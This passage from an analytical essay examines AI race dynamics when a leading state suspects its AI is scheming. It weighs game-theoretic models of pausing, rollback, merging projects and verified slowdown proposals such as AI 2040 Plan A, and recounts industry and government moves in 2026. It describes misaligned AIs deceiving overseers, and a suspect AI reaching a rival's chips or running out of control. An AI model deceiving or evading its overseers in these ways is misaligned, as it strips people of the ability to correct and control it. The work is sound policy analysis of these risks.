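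In this model, the risk comes from the decision to race, so the laggard's victory is as dangerous as the frontrunner's. We can represent an aligned rival by setting the laggard's risk to zero. The frontrunner then has less to fear from losing, so it pauses once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 0.7 times the benefit of victory. The laggard never pauses, because racing improves its chances of winning and no longer endangers it.

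Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to become more attractive as governments take loss of control more seriously. That may be true of the leading state, but a rival state that trusted its own AI could share all those fears and still race.

#### When fear of catastrophe makes no difference

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous shared danger may not slow a race. Suppose each state has a 40% chance that its AI is aligned. An aligned AI is worth 100 to the state that deploys first and nothing to the other, while a misaligned AI is worth −100 to both. The state that deploys also loses 10 either way. Going first is then worth −30 on average (40 − 60 − 10), while letting the other state go first is worth −60. Both states therefore rush to deploy, even though each expects a loss.

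Making the catastrophe worse doesn't help, because it lowers both numbers by the same amount. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, mutual restraint does become stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says the results differ because they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models deployment once the race is under way.

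Tan's result depends on the two states being equally likely to fail. He also considers a state that believes it is more careful than its rival, a belief that gives it an extra reason to go first. He doesn't work through the opposite belief, but his formula covers it. If the rival's AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, letting the rival go first is worth −10, which is better than −30, so the leading state should wait. A larger catastrophe would then strengthen the case for waiting.

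This agrees with the break-even model, but it requires officials to admit that a competitor's AI is safer than theirs. Tan gives examples of company leaders who justified joining the race by claiming to be more careful than the others.

#### Stopping where others can see it

Each side in a real race has many chances to stop. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) was an early attempt to model this, with a race in which competitors can learn more about a risky technology by waiting.

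*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop at any time but can't start again. If each immediately sees when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain point. They may race until disaster is certain if news of a stop travels slowly, or if neither has much confidence that the other is rational. A state that stopped its AI in secret would therefore give up its progress without encouraging anyone else to stop.

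*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume AI development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of it. The leader may then pause until either safety research or the follower catches up. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't pause, because the wait would be too long. Pausing is also harder to sustain when firms keep their best models hidden for longer.

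The two papers differ on what a pause achieves. In *Racing to Ruin*, only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both firms stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an AI that is already too capable stays dangerous during a pause. The second assumption fits a scheming AI much better. If officials froze its development but left it running the power grid, they would lose part of their lead while most of the danger remained.

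In both papers the risk depends only on the most advanced technology, so a follower that catches up is no safer than the leader. Here, by contrast, a leader that paused would let a safer AI catch up. Anyone who cares about the outcome for humanity therefore has another reason to pause, but a firm that cares only about profit does not.

### Choices besides racing and surrender

The leading state could **rebuild from an earlier model**. It would shut down the suspect AI, return to the last version it trusted and train a new one under closer supervision, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain needs three months, but Kokotajlo now says that is nowhere near enough and that solving alignment will probably take more than a year. If he is right, the state would usually lose its lead before the new AI was ready.

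Officials would also find it hard to know which version to return to. If the AI became misaligned gradually, there may be no clear last good version. An earlier version might have the same goals and give more honest answers only because it was worse at deception.

**Merging projects** within the leading state would give the replacement more chips, and so a better chance of staying ahead. Merging with the rival state would also end the race between them. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project to build superintelligence. Its members would have to agree whose orders the AI followed. Scher and colleagues point out that an international body wouldn't know how to align advanced AI any better than a company does. Merging too early could be disastrous, because the misaligned AI might gain access to the rival's chips, and no independent AI would be left to expose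 it.

The rival state could instead **share the safer system**. The leading state would shut down its own AI and use the rival's. But an AI aligned to China, for example, would still obey Beijing while working in American government agencies. Sharing only its alignment methods would be less dangerous. The rival state might agree to this if it feared the leading AI more than it wanted to win. The leading state's engineers would have to check the methods for sabotage, and methods that worked on a weaker AI might fail on a stronger one.

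A promise to share the benefits could also make stopping more acceptable. In Tan's model, neither side has reason to deploy first if the runner-up is sure of half the prize. In the break-even model, a smaller guarantee that raised *S* from 0.4 to 0.6 would lower the threshold from 60% to 40%. But once the rival had won, the leading state could not force it to keep the promise. The guarantee would need to be something the leading state held from the start, such as control of some of the chips that the rival's AI ran on.

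#### A verified slowdown

The remaining choice is for both states to slow down and check on each other. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A, by Kokotajlo and five others. It proposes that the United States and China ban runaway AI research, in which AIs rapidly improve their successors, so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040. Alignment researchers would have more than a decade to work, and could take longer if they still hadn't succeeded.

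Under the plan, companies would publish how they train their most advanced models. Kokotajlo told Axios for *First look* that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This transparency would let other companies and countries catch up, because secrecy makes a lead last. One of the plan's goals is to keep any company or government from being far ahead of everyone else.

The most unusual part of the plan is meant to prevent cheating. Compute would keep growing during the slowdown, so a country that broke the deal could race much faster than before. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. These data centres could contain kill switches that the other side controls, or stand in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would kill nobody and be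 less likely to start a world war.

About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. By the plan's estimate, the first equipment for checking these centres would cost less than $10 billion. A secret project using smuggled chips would struggle to keep up with declared ones.

Scher and colleagues propose a stricter agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Several models from 2025 exceeded this limit. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored building. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability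 to about a third each year. Without such restrictions, ordinary computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI.

Neither proposal was designed for a state that already has a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues stress that a halt has to come before anyone trains one. Once someone has, inspectors would have to control how people run AIs as well as how they train them, which is far more intrusive. A leading state that discovered its AI was scheming would have to shut it down first, and then ask the rival to slow down when the rival had most to gain by continuing.

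The rival state might still agree if it was far behind and couldn't tell whether the shutdown had worked. It would be least likely to agree if it expected to take the lead within months. So both governments would find it easier to sign such a deal while neither knew whose AI would turn out to be misaligned.

Other countries would also have to join. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most of these programmes are probably far behind, but Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

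Plan A gives its proposal, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse. An official who disagreed with him about how hard alignment is could reasonably prefer a shorter pause that was easier to negotiate.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

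Leaders of AI companies have repeatedly said they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, starts from this exchange.

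In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to do this. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies already ahead.

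In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused the training of its most capable models. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, so the August pause set the United States back only slightly in its race with China. These pauses are evidence that a company will accept a delay when its models misbehave, but they don't show that it would stop if it expected to lose the race as a result.

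President Trump refused to slow American AI down. When the AI Futures Project released Plan A, Axios listed obstacles that included a deadlocked Congress, tension with China and an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. A president who opposed a general slowdown might still shut down one AI that had plainly turned against him. But he would have less time to investigate it, because American companies and their Chinese competitors would have no agreement to wait.

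The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The dialogue could give Washington a way to warn Beijing that an American AI was out of control before Beijing mistook the AI's actions for an American attack, though it wouldn't slow either country's AI development. American officials would hesitate to send that warning, because Beijing would also learn from it that the United States might be about to stop its own AI.
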